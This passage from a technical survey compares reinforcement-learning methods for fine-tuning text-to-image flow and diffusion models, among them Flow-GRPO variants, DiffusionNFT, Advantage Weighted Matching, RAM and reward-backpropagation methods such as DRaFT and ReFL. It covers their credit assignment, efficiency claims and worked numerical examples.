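In a simple model, each of ten steps makes an independent, normally distributed contribution to the reward, all with the same spread. About 40% of the steps in an above-average rollout then lower the reward. With 40 steps, the share is 45%. The mistakes in credit cancel only over many images, and until then the leftover noise pushes the model in random directions.

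In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) decoded the clean-output prediction at every step of two rollouts for the same prompt and scored each prediction with PickScore. One rollout's score fell early and recovered, while the other's dropped sharply somewhat later. Both ended at about 0.90, so Flow-GRPO would treat them almost identically. Savani and colleagues instead credit each step with the change in score it produced, and report faster learning and a higher final reward than with Flow-GRPO. Their method needs no extra denoising, but it relies on scores of blurred early predictions.

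*DenseGRPO* (2026) avoids scoring blurred predictions by running the deterministic sampler to the end from each intermediate latent and scoring the finished picture. A step's reward is the score after it minus the score before it. Suppose the picture completed from the starting noise scores 0.50, and the pictures completed after the first three steps score 0.60, 0.45 and 0.75. The three steps then receive +0.10, −0.15 and +0.30. These rewards add up to 0.25, the total improvement, so the method divides the improvement among the steps without adding extra reward. The second step gets a negative reward even though the score rose overall.

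The extra information requires more computation. If each completion uses the remaining steps of a ten-step schedule, one rollout takes 55 network evaluations instead of 10, and 11 scores instead of one. A comparison by training steps alone would therefore favour DenseGRPO.

The step rewards also showed that when the noise parameter a was fixed for the whole rollout, whether at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, the sampler explored an unsuitable range of outcomes at some steps. DenseGRPO therefore calibrates the noise separately for each step.

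### Branching from one noisy state

TempFlow-GRPO (He et al.) isolates the effect of a step by making it the only random one. It runs the sampler deterministically to a chosen noise level, takes one random step, and continues deterministically to the finished image. Several branches start from the same latent with different noise, so any difference between their rewards must come from that step.

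In a test with 200 prompts and 24 branches each, the spread of PickScore was largest when the random step was among the first three and almost zero when it came near the end. This fits the earlier observation that high-noise steps settle the layout. However, Flow-GRPO's update has the opposite emphasis. Working out the gradient shows that each step's contribution includes the factor

√(h(1 − σ)/σ)

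For steps of equal size, this is nine times larger at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards worsens the problem when a group contains only branches from one step. Late branches may differ only slightly, yet after the division their advantages are as large as those of early branches with completely different layouts.

He et al. correct this by multiplying each step's loss by the size of its injected noise, s√h, and scaling the weights so that they average one. The factor above then becomes proportional to h alone, so steps of equal size count equally. They also compute advantages only among images that share the same starting noise, because some starting noises give better images regardless of what happens later. They use four starting noises with six branches each to keep the group size at 24. This split was a compromise, since more starting noises helped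 early in training and more branches helped later.

On GenEval, TempFlow-GRPO reached 97% after 3,800 training steps, compared with 88% for Flow-GRPO. It reached 95% in about 2,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took 5,600. Noise weighting made the biggest difference, raising accuracy from 82% to 92% at step 1,200. Branching added about 5 points, and grouping by starting noise added about 2. With PickScore as the reward, TempFlow-GRPO's final score was 1.7% higher than Flow-GRPO's.

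These GenEval comparisons match the group size and the number of training steps, but not the computation. A TempFlow-GRPO step involves much more sampling because each branching point needs its own completed and scored images. On PickScore, He and colleagues also plotted the reward against GPU-hours, and their method stayed ahead. That is better evidence of efficiency, although PickScore is the easier of the two rewards. The case for noise weighting is the clearest, because it needs no additional images.

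Other methods branch more than once. BranchGRPO splits its branches again at later steps, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes TreeGRPO, which arranges rollouts as a search tree and compares siblings that split at the same node. Lee and colleagues treat branches from one state as repeated samples of the same quantity. Training on all of them has the same effect as training toward their average, so branching makes the estimate less noisy.

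### When the ratios stop working

*GRPO-Guard* (2025) addresses a problem with the probability ratios that can occur even when credit is assigned correctly. If the mean of a step has moved by d standard deviations since sampling, the logarithm of the ratio is dξ − d²/2, where ξ is the standard normal noise drawn at that step. The first term averages zero, but the second is always negative, so most ratios fall below one as the model moves. At d = 1, only 31% of draws have a ratio above one.

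This unbalances the clipping. Steps from bad images quickly reach the lower limit and stop contributing to the gradient, while steps from good images rarely reach the upper limit and continue to contribute. The imbalance also differs between steps. For equal step sizes, the same change in velocity gives a d nine times larger at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 0.9, so one clipping range can't suit both.

GRPO-Guard normalizes the ratios so that clipping works as intended at every noise level. It also multiplies the loss at each step by 1/h to even out the gradients. The paper argues that a few dominant steps otherwise make the model over-optimize for a single noise level. It reports that the training reward rises about as fast as without these changes, with much less over-optimization. It also finds that TempFlow-GRPO's weighting speeds up training but makes over-optimization more likely, which is a reason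 to be cautious about the gains from that weighting. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (2026) calculates how much each step's ratio should vary and uses that as a budget for the update.

In *DexOPD*, Ke, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluated an SD3.5-M model that another group had trained for text rendering with GRPO-Guard. Its OCR score rose from 0.549 before training to 0.944, while GenEval accuracy fell from 0.634 to 0.614 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.26. The results confirm that the method trains well, but without a matching Flow-GRPO run they can't isolate the effect of the corrected ratios.

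### Moving toward the better of two images

All the methods so far reinforce the random noise that the sampler happened to draw. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, use noise only to produce alternatives. They generate two images from the same starting noise, with a little randomness at each step so that details differ while the layout mostly stays the same. They then compute the difference between the images, Δx, and between their rewards, ΔR, and train the velocities at all steps of both rollouts to move the endpoint in the direction

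ΔR · Δx

The product ΔR · Δx always points from the worse image to the better one, because swapping the two images reverses both signs. When the images differ only slightly, ΔR is about ∇R · Δx, so moving the image along ΔR · Δx changes the reward by about (∇R · Δx)², which can't be negative. The scorer only has to return one number for each image. In practice, the method divides Δx by its squared size, because a larger difference between the images would otherwise count twice, once through Δx and once through ΔR.

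The method gives every step the same direction in image space rather than working out which step was responsible. This relies on the assumption that a change to a noisy latent leads to a similar change in the finished picture. Image editing relies on the same assumption when someone adds a green blob to a half-denoised image and the remaining steps turn it into a tree. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, and prove only that the update helps on average under certain conditions.

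Their comparison with Flow-GRPO is one of the most careful in this literature. Both methods used SD3.5-M with 40 sampling steps, no CFG or KL penalty, and the same number of network and reward evaluations per epoch. The reward combined PickScore with a vision-language model's judgment of whether the image matched its caption. They changed Flow-GRPO into their method one piece at a time, and the table gives the scores along the way on the prompt-alignment part of OneIG-Bench, which was not a training reward.

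| Version | After 200 epochs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| + new random sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| + paired-difference updates | 82.14 | 83.07 |
| + same starting noise in each group | 81.11 | 83.95 |
| + two images per prompt and more prompts (full method) | 82.13 | 84.25 |

The new sampler accounts for about half of the early gain and almost three quarters of the gain in the best score. It steps slightly past the next noise level and then adds noise to return to it, so the amount of noise in the latent matches the amount the network was trained on at that level. The paired-difference update speeds up learning considerably but hardly changes the best score. Flow-GRPO's sampler therefore caused much of the weakness that had seemed to come from its credit assignment.

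Measured in GPU-hours, the full method reached a chosen reward level 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO with 40 steps and 5 times faster than with 10. The second comparison is fairer because Flow-GRPO usually uses 10 steps. Part of the difference comes from slow code in the official Flow-GRPO implementation, but the advantage remained when McAllister and colleagues estimated the times without such overheads.

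A method that only needs to know which of two images is better can also learn directly from a person. One author compared 3,200 pairs over about four hours, and the model trained on these choices as they came in, without a reward model. The paper shows sample images from this experiment but gives no measurements, so it shows only that the approach is feasible.

Because the two rollouts in each pair receive noise at every step, a difference in reward can't be traced to any single step. *RiDEx* (2026) combines pairs with branching. It takes one noisy state, changes the velocity there by equal amounts in opposite directions, and completes both images in the same way. It also limits the changes to a small set of directions likely to affect the reward. If 100 of 10,000 directions account for more than 1% of the reward's sensitivity, a change within those 100 affects the reward more, on average,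 than a change of the same size in a random direction.

### From pairs to groups

Wan and colleagues extend the comparison to a whole group. Their direction is the covariance between the endpoints and the rewards:

C = average of (endpoint − mean endpoint) × (reward − mean reward)

They prove that giving high-reward images slightly more weight moves the average endpoint in exactly this direction. C also equals the sum of ΔR · Δx over all pairs in the group, divided by the square of the group size. With two images, C matches the direction that McAllister and colleagues use, except in length.

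As an example, suppose the four rewards from before belong to endpoints with coordinates (1.0, 0.5), (1.4, 0.3), (1.2, 0.6) and (1.8, 0.4). The first coordinate tends to be higher in better images, and the second has no linear relation to the reward. The covariance C with the reward is therefore (0.055, 0), and the update raises only the first coordinate. Wan and colleagues rescale C to a root-mean-square size of one, which gives a direction G of (1.41, 0). Subtracting G from the velocity at a noisy state adds σG to the clean-output prediction there.

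Ke and colleagues add this direction to distillation. They train a single student from three specialist models, which were trained on GenEval, text rendering and visual preference. To push the student beyond the specialists, they set its target velocity to differ from the base model's by 2.2 times as much as the specialist's does. For every prompt, they also generate four images from the same starting noise. One comes from the unmodified student. For the other three, they exaggerate the difference between the student and a slowly updated copy of it by 5%, 25% and 50%, so the alternatives lie in the direction of recent training instead of random noise. The rewards of the four images then determine G.

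After 1,000 updates, the student had a GenEval reward of 0.974, an OCR score of 0.952 and an aesthetic score of 6.49. Without the reward-contrast term, the figures were 0.967, 0.941 and 6.44, so most of the performance came from the specialists. The small GenEval gain is uncertain. With the term weighted at 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0, the GenEval reward was 0.953, 0.974 and 0.959, so only the middle weight improved on training without the term. The gains in OCR and aesthetic score are more convincing because they appeared at every positive weight that Ke and colleagues list in their main comparison.

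The effect on GenEval was weak partly because the four images in a group often had the same reward, which left nothing to compare. Only 9.5% of the GenEval groups produced a direction, compared with 26% for text rendering and almost 100% for the aesthetic score. Black-box rewards that change only in whole units therefore limit this method as well, especially once the model gets most prompts right.

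The main comparisons in *DexOPD* match the number of updates but not computation, since the method generates three extra images per prompt. A version with a smaller batch takes the same time per update as ordinary distillation, and Ke and colleagues report that it still beat the other distillation methods on all three main scores. The comparison with reinforcement learning from scratch is much less even. GRPO-Guard, trained on all three tasks together for 1,000 updates, reached 0.720 on GenEval reward and 0.721 on OCR, but it had no specialists to learn from, and the comparison doesn't count the computation used to train them. In the same test, DiffusionART reached 0.903 on OCR, but its GenEval accuracy fell from 0.634 to 0.485. Wan and colleagues had reported stable training without tuning for each task, but this stability may not extend to several rewards at once.

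## Training on re-noised finished images

Policy-gradient methods need the whole rollout because they train on the random steps the sampler took. Another family keeps only the finished image and its score. These methods add fresh noise ε to the endpoint y, as in pretraining, and train the network to predict the velocity u = ε − y from the noisy latent z. The score determines how strongly the prediction moves toward or away from that velocity.

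Since the loss doesn't depend on the sampler's steps, any sampler can make the images, including the fast deterministic ones that Flow-GRPO can't train on. One image can also supply training examples at many noise levels, each with fresh noise.

### Reward-weighted regression

The simplest version multiplies the pretraining loss by the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

r · ‖v_θ(z) − u‖²

Suppose two images, with velocities of 2 and 0, are equally likely to have produced the noisy latent z. The pretraining loss would make the network predict 1. If the loss is weighted by the images' rewards, 0.9 and 0.1, the best prediction is the weighted average, (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 1.8. Over the whole distribution, ideal training multiplies each image's probability by its reward and rescales.

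The weakness is that training on any image with a positive reward moves the network's prediction toward that image, however bad it is. An image with a reward of 0.1 has a weak effect, and one with a reward of 0 has none. The network can learn that an image is bad only when better images have a stronger effect at the same noisy state z. This rarely happens at low noise, because z fits just one image.

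Zheng and colleagues tested this by removing the part of their loss that handles bad images, which leaves a form of reward-weighted regression. The rewards collapsed almost immediately. They note that the equivalent method for language models, training only on good answers, remains a strong baseline.

They do not analyse the cause, but a model that learns from its own output can lose variety even without a reward. For example, if the data have one coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and the sampler takes ten equal steps, its step errors reduce the standard deviation of the generated values to 0.88, even with the exact velocity. If a new model learns these values perfectly, with equal weights, its samples have a standard deviation of 0.77. Reward-weighted regression includes this kind of self-training in every round.

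### How DiffusionNFT uses bad images

DiffusionNFT (the letters stand for negative-aware fine-tuning) gives bad images an effect of their own. It first converts each raw reward to a weight:

r = ½ + ½ · clip((reward − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

Z sets the scale and can be the standard deviation over all images. An image with an average score always gets a weight of 0.5. If a group scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and Z is 0.375, the weights are 0.10, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.90.

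The method then builds two predictions from the network's velocity v_θ and the rollout policy's velocity v_old:

v⁺ = v_old + β(v_θ − v_old)

v⁻ = v_old − β(v_θ − v_old)

With β = 1, v⁺ is the network's own prediction and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of v_old. The loss compares both with the velocity toward the sampled image:

r‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r)‖v⁻ − u‖²

For a bad image the second term dominates. Moving v⁻ toward the image moves v_θ in the opposite direction. Expanding the squares turns the loss into β²‖v_θ − v*‖² plus terms that do not depend on v_θ, where

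v* = v_old + ((2r − 1)/β)(u − v_old)

This v* is the intermediate target for one image at one noisy state. With v_old = 1, u = 2 and β = 1, a weight of 0.9 gives a target of 1.8, most of the way from v_old to u. An average image has a weight of 0.5, which gives 1.0, the same as v_old. A weight of 0.1 gives 0.2, which is as far from v_old as 1.8 but in the opposite direction.

Smaller values of the parameter β make the move larger. Zheng and colleagues used 1 or 0.1. With β at 0.1, the target for the good image in this example is 9, far beyond the image itself.

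### Why the targets need averaging

A single target is a poor guide to improving the reward, because most of the difference between u and v_old comes from details of that image and from the noise just added to it, which may have nothing to do with the reward. Moving away from one bad image also doesn't necessarily lead to a good one.

Suppose four equally likely images have weights of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and velocities of 2, 0, 2 and 0 in a coordinate unrelated to quality. With v_old = 1 and β = 1, the targets are 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8. Each differs from v_old by 0.8, but their average is 1.0, so the changes cancel. If the velocities were 2, 2, 0 and 0 instead, all four targets would be 1.8, and their average would be 0.8 above v_old.

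In general, the average target is v_old plus 2/β times the covariance between r and u at that noisy state. DiffusionART uses a covariance between rewards and endpoints for the same purpose, but computes it from one group of images. In DiffusionNFT, the network averages over many images and noise draws, including those at similar noisy states, so the method never calculates the covariance explicitly.

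The covariance formula assumes that v_old equals the average of u at z. If it doesn't, the average target contains an extra term equal to their difference times the average of (2r − 1)/β at z. Centring the rewards keeps the average of 2r − 1 close to zero over all images, so the contributions of good and bad images to this term largely cancel. In reward-weighted regression all the weights are positive, so the contributions don't cancel, which may help explain the collapse.

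Zheng and colleagues state the result as a policy improvement theorem. Let p_good be the distribution obtained by multiplying each image's probability under the rollout policy by r and rescaling. Its average r is higher than the rollout policy's unless all images have the same r. For example, two equally likely images with r values of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average r of 0.5. Under p_good they appear 90% and 10% of the time, which raises the average to 0.82.

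The theorem gives the loss's optimum as

v_old + (2/β) · a · (v_good − v_old)

where v_good is the exact velocity for p_good and a is the average r of the images that could have produced z. It assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, and a v_old that is exact for the rollout policy's own images. If β equals 2a, the optimum is v_good, and the expected r must improve.

In practice, β is constant while a varies between noisy states. With β = 1, the optimum equals v_good only at states where a = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the optimum at those states is ten times as far from v_old as v_good is. The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the update, but it does not guarantee that the algorithm, as Zheng and colleagues run it, improves the reward in every round.

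### What DiffusionNFT achieved

On SD3.5-M, DiffusionNFT raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations. Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 iterations to reach 0.95, even though it started from 0.63 because it used CFG. Zheng and colleagues report that, across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time, so the often-quoted factor of 25 is the best case.

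The DiffusionNFT paper also reports results for Flow-GRPO trained from the same unguided model, which makes for a fairer comparison. Flow-GRPO took between two and about seven times as many iterations as DiffusionNFT and scored slightly lower on each measure. On GenEval, it reached 0.97 after 4,000 iterations, against 0.98 after 1,000 for DiffusionNFT. On text rendering, it reached 0.96 after 1,000, against 0.97 after 150. On PickScore, it reached 23.62 after 4,000, against 24.03 after 2,000.

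This method trains the model on its own generated images, so their quality affects what it learns. Deterministic sampling worked better than SDE sampling for collecting these images, especially with PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues weighted the loss by 1 − σ, which emphasizes low noise levels, and was more stable when they gave high noise levels more weight. Their final version divides the squared error of the clean-output prediction by its average absolute error, which avoids choosing a weight for each noise level.

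### Advantage Weighted Matching

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why methods like Flow-GRPO are slow. These methods reinforce steps that end at noisy latents, and the paper proves that training on these steps is equivalent to denoising training with a noisy target. The correct prediction is the same on average, but each training example is less reliable.

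The extra variance has an exact formula. If the step goes from noise level σ to τ, every coordinate of the target score gains a variance of

(1 − σ)²τ² / (σ²(σ²(1 − τ)² − τ²(1 − σ)²))

For data with a standard normal distribution, the target at σ = 0.5 has a variance of 2.0 when training uses the clean endpoint, and 5.2 when it uses the next latent of a ten-step schedule, at τ = 0.4. With 40 steps, the next latent is at τ = 0.475 and the variance is 20, although a longer rollout also provides more steps to average over. The theorem ignores step-size errors and assumes an SDE with full noise, equivalent to a = √2 in Flow-GRPO's formula. Flow-GRPO uses a = 0.7, so these figures do not apply to it exactly.

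Xue and colleagues also tested the explanation without a reward. They pretrained small image models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, once with clean targets and once with noisy ones, and kept everything else the same. The models trained on noisy targets improved in the same way, but much more slowly. This is good evidence that target noise slows learning, though we can't tell from it how much of Flow-GRPO's training time is due to that noise.

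Their method, Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), treats the whole image as a single action. A policy gradient then needs the probability of the finished image, which diffusion models do not provide directly. AWM substitutes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a bound on the log-probability that depends on how accurately the model denoises the image at many noise levels. With advantage A, the loss is essentially

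A‖v_θ − u‖² + β‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

The method removes the noisy step targets and the dependence on a particular sampler. The theoretical weight at each noise level is (1 − σ)/σ, but a weight of 1 or σ worked better. The main experiments use σ, so the training objective is no longer strictly the bound. Each image is generated in 14 steps and used for training at six noise levels.

On SD3.5-M, AWM reached a GenEval score of 0.985. Xue and colleagues report that it matched Flow-GRPO's 0.95 with 16.5 times less compute, although a figure caption in the same paper gives a factor of 8. For text rendering, AWM reached an accuracy of 0.92 in 21.8 GPU-hours, while Flow-GRPO took 415.9 to reach 0.89. On PickScore, AWM reached 23.11 in 27.6 GPU-hours, while Flow-GRPO took 956.1 to reach 23.01. AWM took 992 GPU-hours to reach 24.03, so the 35-fold reduction in compute applies only up to Flow-GRPO's score.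 On FLUX, AWM used 8.5 times less compute at equal scores for text rendering and 6.8 times less for PickScore.

### Reinforce Adjoint Matching

AWM starts from a policy gradient, and DiffusionNFT starts from a contrast between good and bad images. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, RAM, that starts from the reward-tilted distribution. Bergmeister and colleagues prove that the optimal model changes which finished images are likely but not how a finished image relates to its noisy versions. At the optimum, adding noise to a generated image therefore gives the right training states.

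The ideal velocity is the reference velocity minus σ/(1 − σ) · ∇V/α. RAM approximates V by the plain expected reward under the current model, and uses the same idea as a policy gradient to differentiate it without a reward gradient:

∇E[r(y) | z] = E[r(y) · ∇log p(y | z) | z]

By Bayes' rule, ∇log p(y | z) equals (1 − σ)/σ · (v − u), where v is the exact velocity for the current model's images. The factors containing σ cancel, and with the network's prediction in place of v, the intermediate target becomes

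v_ref + (r/α)(u − v_θ)

Training treats this target as a constant, so gradients flow only through the prediction compared with it. In practice, r is a group-relative advantage, with the standard deviation taken over the whole batch. With v_θ = v_ref = 1, u = 2 and α = 1, normalized rewards of 0.8 and −0.8 give targets of 1.8 and 0.2, the same as in the DiffusionNFT example.

The method also removes the backward pass through the sampler that Adjoint Matching needs, but in doing so it drops a term that accounts for how changing z affects the penalty for later departures from the reference. In the earlier threshold example, where the ideal correction to the clean-output prediction is 0.16, RAM's formula gives 0.10 when the expectation uses the reference's images and 0.22 when it uses images from the ideal tilted model. Training would therefore push a model that had already reached the ideal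 past it. The error disappears when the data are normally distributed and the reward is linear, and for small rewards RAM's correction agrees with the ideal one to first order.

Bergmeister and colleagues also tried several ways to keep the missing term. In a two-dimensional test, all recovered the tilted distribution but gave noisier targets than RAM. The team judged them impractical for images because the estimates were too noisy or required a backward pass through a stored rollout.

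For the image experiments, they retrained DiffusionNFT and AWM with the same number of prompts and images per step as RAM, and took most of the Flow-GRPO results from the original Flow-GRPO paper. All results below are for SD3.5-M, with training steps in brackets. The last column gives the DeQA score after training on text rendering.

| Method | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | DeQA after text training |
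|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 (over 5,000) | 0.92 (1,200) | 23.31 (over 3,000) | 4.06 |
| AWM, retrained | 0.83 (300) | 0.97 (200) | 23.39 (1,000) | 2.83 |
| DiffusionNFT, retrained | 0.95 (900) | 0.96 (100) | 23.29 (1,400) | 3.01 |
| RAM | 0.97 (270) | 0.97 (60) | 23.67 (300) | 3.90 |

RAM matched Flow-GRPO's best reward in 34 to 50 times fewer training steps. On GenEval, each step took 0.66 GPU-hours, compared with 0.70 for Flow-GRPO, so RAM reduced computation by a similar factor. Its 270 GenEval steps took about 180 GPU-hours in total. RAM re-noises each image eight times, and Bergmeister and colleagues attribute much of the gain over Flow-GRPO to the greater independence of the resulting training states.

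The comparison with AWM is less certain. Xue and colleagues reported 0.985 on GenEval with 72 prompts per step, while the retrained version used 48 and reached only 0.83. Some of RAM's advantage in image quality, as measured by DeQA, may also come from CFG. Bergmeister and colleagues used CFG when evaluating RAM but not the retrained baselines, because it lowered the task rewards of both baselines.

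### What the losses have in common

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, show that these methods are closely related. Their reward-based velocity matching (RVM) uses the loss

½w‖v_θ − u‖² + ½b‖v_θ − v_anchor‖²

The weight w comes from the reward and may be negative. The anchor is another copy of the model, and b determines how strongly the loss keeps the network close to it. With suitable choices, this loss has the same gradient as each of the other losses on the same training examples, apart from overall scaling.

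| Method | Weight w on the sampled image | Anchor | Anchor strength b |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | 2r − 1 | rollout policy | β − w |
| AWM, one update per batch | advantage | reference | constant |
| RAM | normalized reward | pretrained reference | 1 |

The last column matters for bad images. Suppose the anchor's velocity is 1, u = 2 and w = −0.8. With a constant b of 1, the loss for this image is lowest at a velocity of −3. With DiffusionNFT's rule and β = 1, b rises to 1.8 and the minimum moves to 0.2. If w falls below −1 while b stays at 1, the loss for a single image has no minimum. AWM and RAM avoid diverging because they average over good and bad images and generate new ones after each update.

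RVM weights images by reward alone, without the likelihood ratio that corrects for images from an older copy of the model. A method that keeps this ratio and uses an ELBO has to estimate the ratio's logarithm from a few noise draws and then exponentiate it. If the true ratio is 1 and the estimated logarithm has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the average estimate is 1.13. RVM avoids this estimation error but does not correct for the age of the images.

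Choi and colleagues report that RVM performs as well as or better than DiffusionNFT and RAM on SD3.5-M and two video generators, and that it needs less compute for rollouts and updates than the policy-gradient methods they tested. RVM, DiffusionNFT and RAM would be expected to produce similar results because they share a gradient. They differ mainly in their choice of reward weights and anchor.

### Loss or likelihood estimate

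*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the same lead author. To try to isolate what makes training on finished images efficient, the researchers varied the policy-gradient loss, the estimate of an image's likelihood and the sampler. They compared GRPO with three simpler losses, one of which has no clipping and does not divide the advantages by a standard deviation. For the likelihood, they compared the ELBO with the sum of the step probabilities that Flow-GRPO uses.

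The choice of likelihood estimate mattered most. Using the ELBO gave faster training and higher peak scores with different losses, while removing the clipping made little difference. Deterministic sampling made training more efficient still. The best combination raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 H100 GPU hours, reportedly 4.6 times more efficient than Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT.

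These results support Xue and colleagues' explanation, but replacing the likelihood estimate changes several things at once. It replaces noisy targets with clean ones and allows any choice of noise levels. It also permits deterministic sampling, which has no step probabilities, so it is impossible to test every estimate with every sampler. Some of the gain may come from abandoning Flow-GRPO's sampler, whose weakness McAllister and colleagues had already shown.

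DiffusionNFT is also efficient, though it doesn't estimate any likelihood. Like the ELBO methods, it regresses toward a clean image, which is a more plausible cause of the efficiency than accurate likelihoods. Details of the loss still seem to matter within this family. Bergmeister and colleagues retrained three methods that all learn from re-noised images, and these scored between 0.83 and 0.97 on GenEval.

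The speed-up factors from different papers are inconsistent. The figures from Choi and colleagues imply that Flow-GRPO needs about 410 GPU-hours to reach 0.95 on GenEval, while those from Bergmeister and colleagues imply at least 3,500. Hardware and code can explain some of the difference, but a method can look eight times better simply because its baseline ran slower. The 4.6-fold and twofold gains together imply that DiffusionNFT is only 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO on GenEval. All these groups found that training on re-noised images is faster, so that finding is much better established than the size of the speed-up.

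### Re-noised states and sampled states

The known weakness of these methods is that the network trains on states it may not encounter when generating images. During generation, each noisy latent comes from the network's earlier predictions and contains their errors, whereas a re-noised latent contains a finished image and fresh noise. For example, if a sampler passes through a state in which two giraffes have partly merged and later separates them, adding noise to the finished picture will not reproduce that state, so the network is not directly trained to recover from it.

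Re-noised latents and latents from an SDE rollout would have the same distribution at each noise level if the velocities were exact and the steps infinitely small. Xue and colleagues count it as an advantage that re-noising is exact, because the latents on an SDE rollout contain step-size errors. But the finished model also samples in a finite number of steps, so its latents will contain such errors too.

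Reward training can add to the mismatch. Bergmeister and colleagues show that re-noised states match those of their ideal stochastic sampler exactly at the start of training and at the optimum, but not necessarily in between. They argue that a method defined by its end point only needs to be exact at that point, and report that re-noising worked well throughout training. However, RAM's end point only approximates that optimum, so the argument does not fully cover RAM.

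The effect of the number of steps is easy to calculate when the data has one coordinate and follows a standard normal distribution. The table compares the spread of the latents at σ = 0.5, calculated with the exact velocity and equal steps.

| Sampling steps | Standard deviation during sampling | After re-noising the endpoints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.559 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 3% |
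| 10 | 0.663 | 0.666 | 0.4% |

The difference is small at ten steps, which is consistent with the good results on SD3.5-M. It grows quickly with fewer steps, and a few-step model also has fewer steps left to correct an error. DiffusionNFT re-noises images to the noise levels its sampler uses, but this matches only the amount of noise, not the rest of the state.

Step-distilled models also break an assumption in the theory behind DiffusionNFT, that the model's velocity is the average of u. A model that makes an image in two or four steps has to predict something close to a finished picture even at high noise, where the average of all compatible pictures is a blur. The extra term in the average target therefore no longer vanishes, and at noisy states where most of the images are good, it pulls the network toward the blur. Xue and colleagues suggest using step-distilled models to speed up sampling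 in future work, and Bergmeister and colleagues also leave few-step generators for later. Their published results come from ordinary multi-step models, so they don't measure the effect of this mismatch.

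## Using the gradient of the reward

The methods described so far use only each image's score, so they have to infer from many images which changes would raise it. But seven of the nine scorers in the first table are neural networks, and one backward pass through such a network gives the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel value. For a 512 × 512 colour image, that is 786,432 numbers instead of one.

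Together these derivatives form the gradient ∇r. For a small change δ to the image x,

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + ∇r · δ

The score therefore rises fastest when δ points along ∇r. Because the generator works on latents, the backward pass continues through the frozen decoder to give a direction for changing the latent y. The approximation holds only for small changes, and the score may rise without any visible improvement in the picture.

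A differentiable reward can measure something other than human taste. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) also trained generators with rewards based on how well an image compresses and on an object detector's output. A detector's confidence changes smoothly with the pixels, unlike GenEval's object count.

### Backpropagating through the sampler

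Clark and colleagues call their method DRaFT, for direct reward fine-tuning. It treats the whole sampler as one very deep network that turns noise into an image and uses the same weights at every step. AlignProp, which *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) introduced shortly afterwards, takes the same approach. The backward pass starts with the reward's gradient g at the finished latent and works back toward the noise. At each denoising step of size h, it performs two operations:

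1. It adds −h(∂v/∂θ)ᵀg to the gradient for the weights θ.
2. It replaces g with (I − h ∂v/∂z)ᵀg, which is the gradient for the latent one step earlier.

The second operation can make training unstable, because it multiplies g by another matrix at every step. If each matrix stretched g by 20%, g would be about 9,100 times longer after 50 steps. If each shrank it by 20%, only about 1/70,000 of its length would remain. Clark and colleagues report that backpropagating through the full sampler can make gradients explode.

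Memory is the other limit, because a backward pass normally needs the intermediate results of every network call. The AlignProp paper puts the total for a modern generator at several terabytes of GPU memory. Clark and colleagues reduce memory use by training LoRA adapters and by gradient checkpointing, which stores only the latent at each step. Checkpointing takes more computation because it recomputes the other results when the backward pass reaches that step.

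Both groups also cut the backward pass short. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives a formula for AlignProp in which the gradient sums the contributions of a limited number of steps. AlignProp varies the cutoff at random, while DRaFT-K always uses the last K steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps, Clark and colleagues found that a short backward pass improved the reward faster even when they measured speed in training steps instead of computation. Using only the last step gave the best reward for a given amount of computation.

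Differentiating only one step also makes it possible to reduce the random error in the gradient with little extra computation. The DRaFT-LV variant does this by adding fresh noise to the finished image, denoising it again and summing the reward gradients. Two extra noise draws made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1. They added around 10% to the computation because they require no new rollout.

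ReFL (reward feedback learning) is older than either method. *ImageReward* (2023) introduced it together with the ImageReward scorer, which was trained on 137,000 expert comparisons. ReFL runs the sampler without gradients to a random late step, predicts the clean output from there, and scores that prediction instead of a finished image. The gradient then passes through the scorer, the decoder and a single call to the diffusion network. In the implementation Clark and colleagues describe, the random step is one of the last 20 of 50.

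In the earlier one-coordinate example, z = 1.25 and σ = 0.25, so a predicted velocity of −2.6 gives a clean-output prediction of 1.9. If the reward is −(y − 2)², its slope at 1.9 is 0.2. The clean-output prediction changes by −σ for each unit of velocity, so the slope with respect to the velocity is −0.25 × 0.2 = −0.05. Gradient ascent therefore makes the velocity more negative, toward the correct value of −3.

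| Method | What it scores | Network calls in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | finished image | every sampling step |
| DRaFT-K | finished image | last K steps |
| AlignProp | finished image | a random number of steps |
| ReFL | clean-output prediction at a random late step | one |

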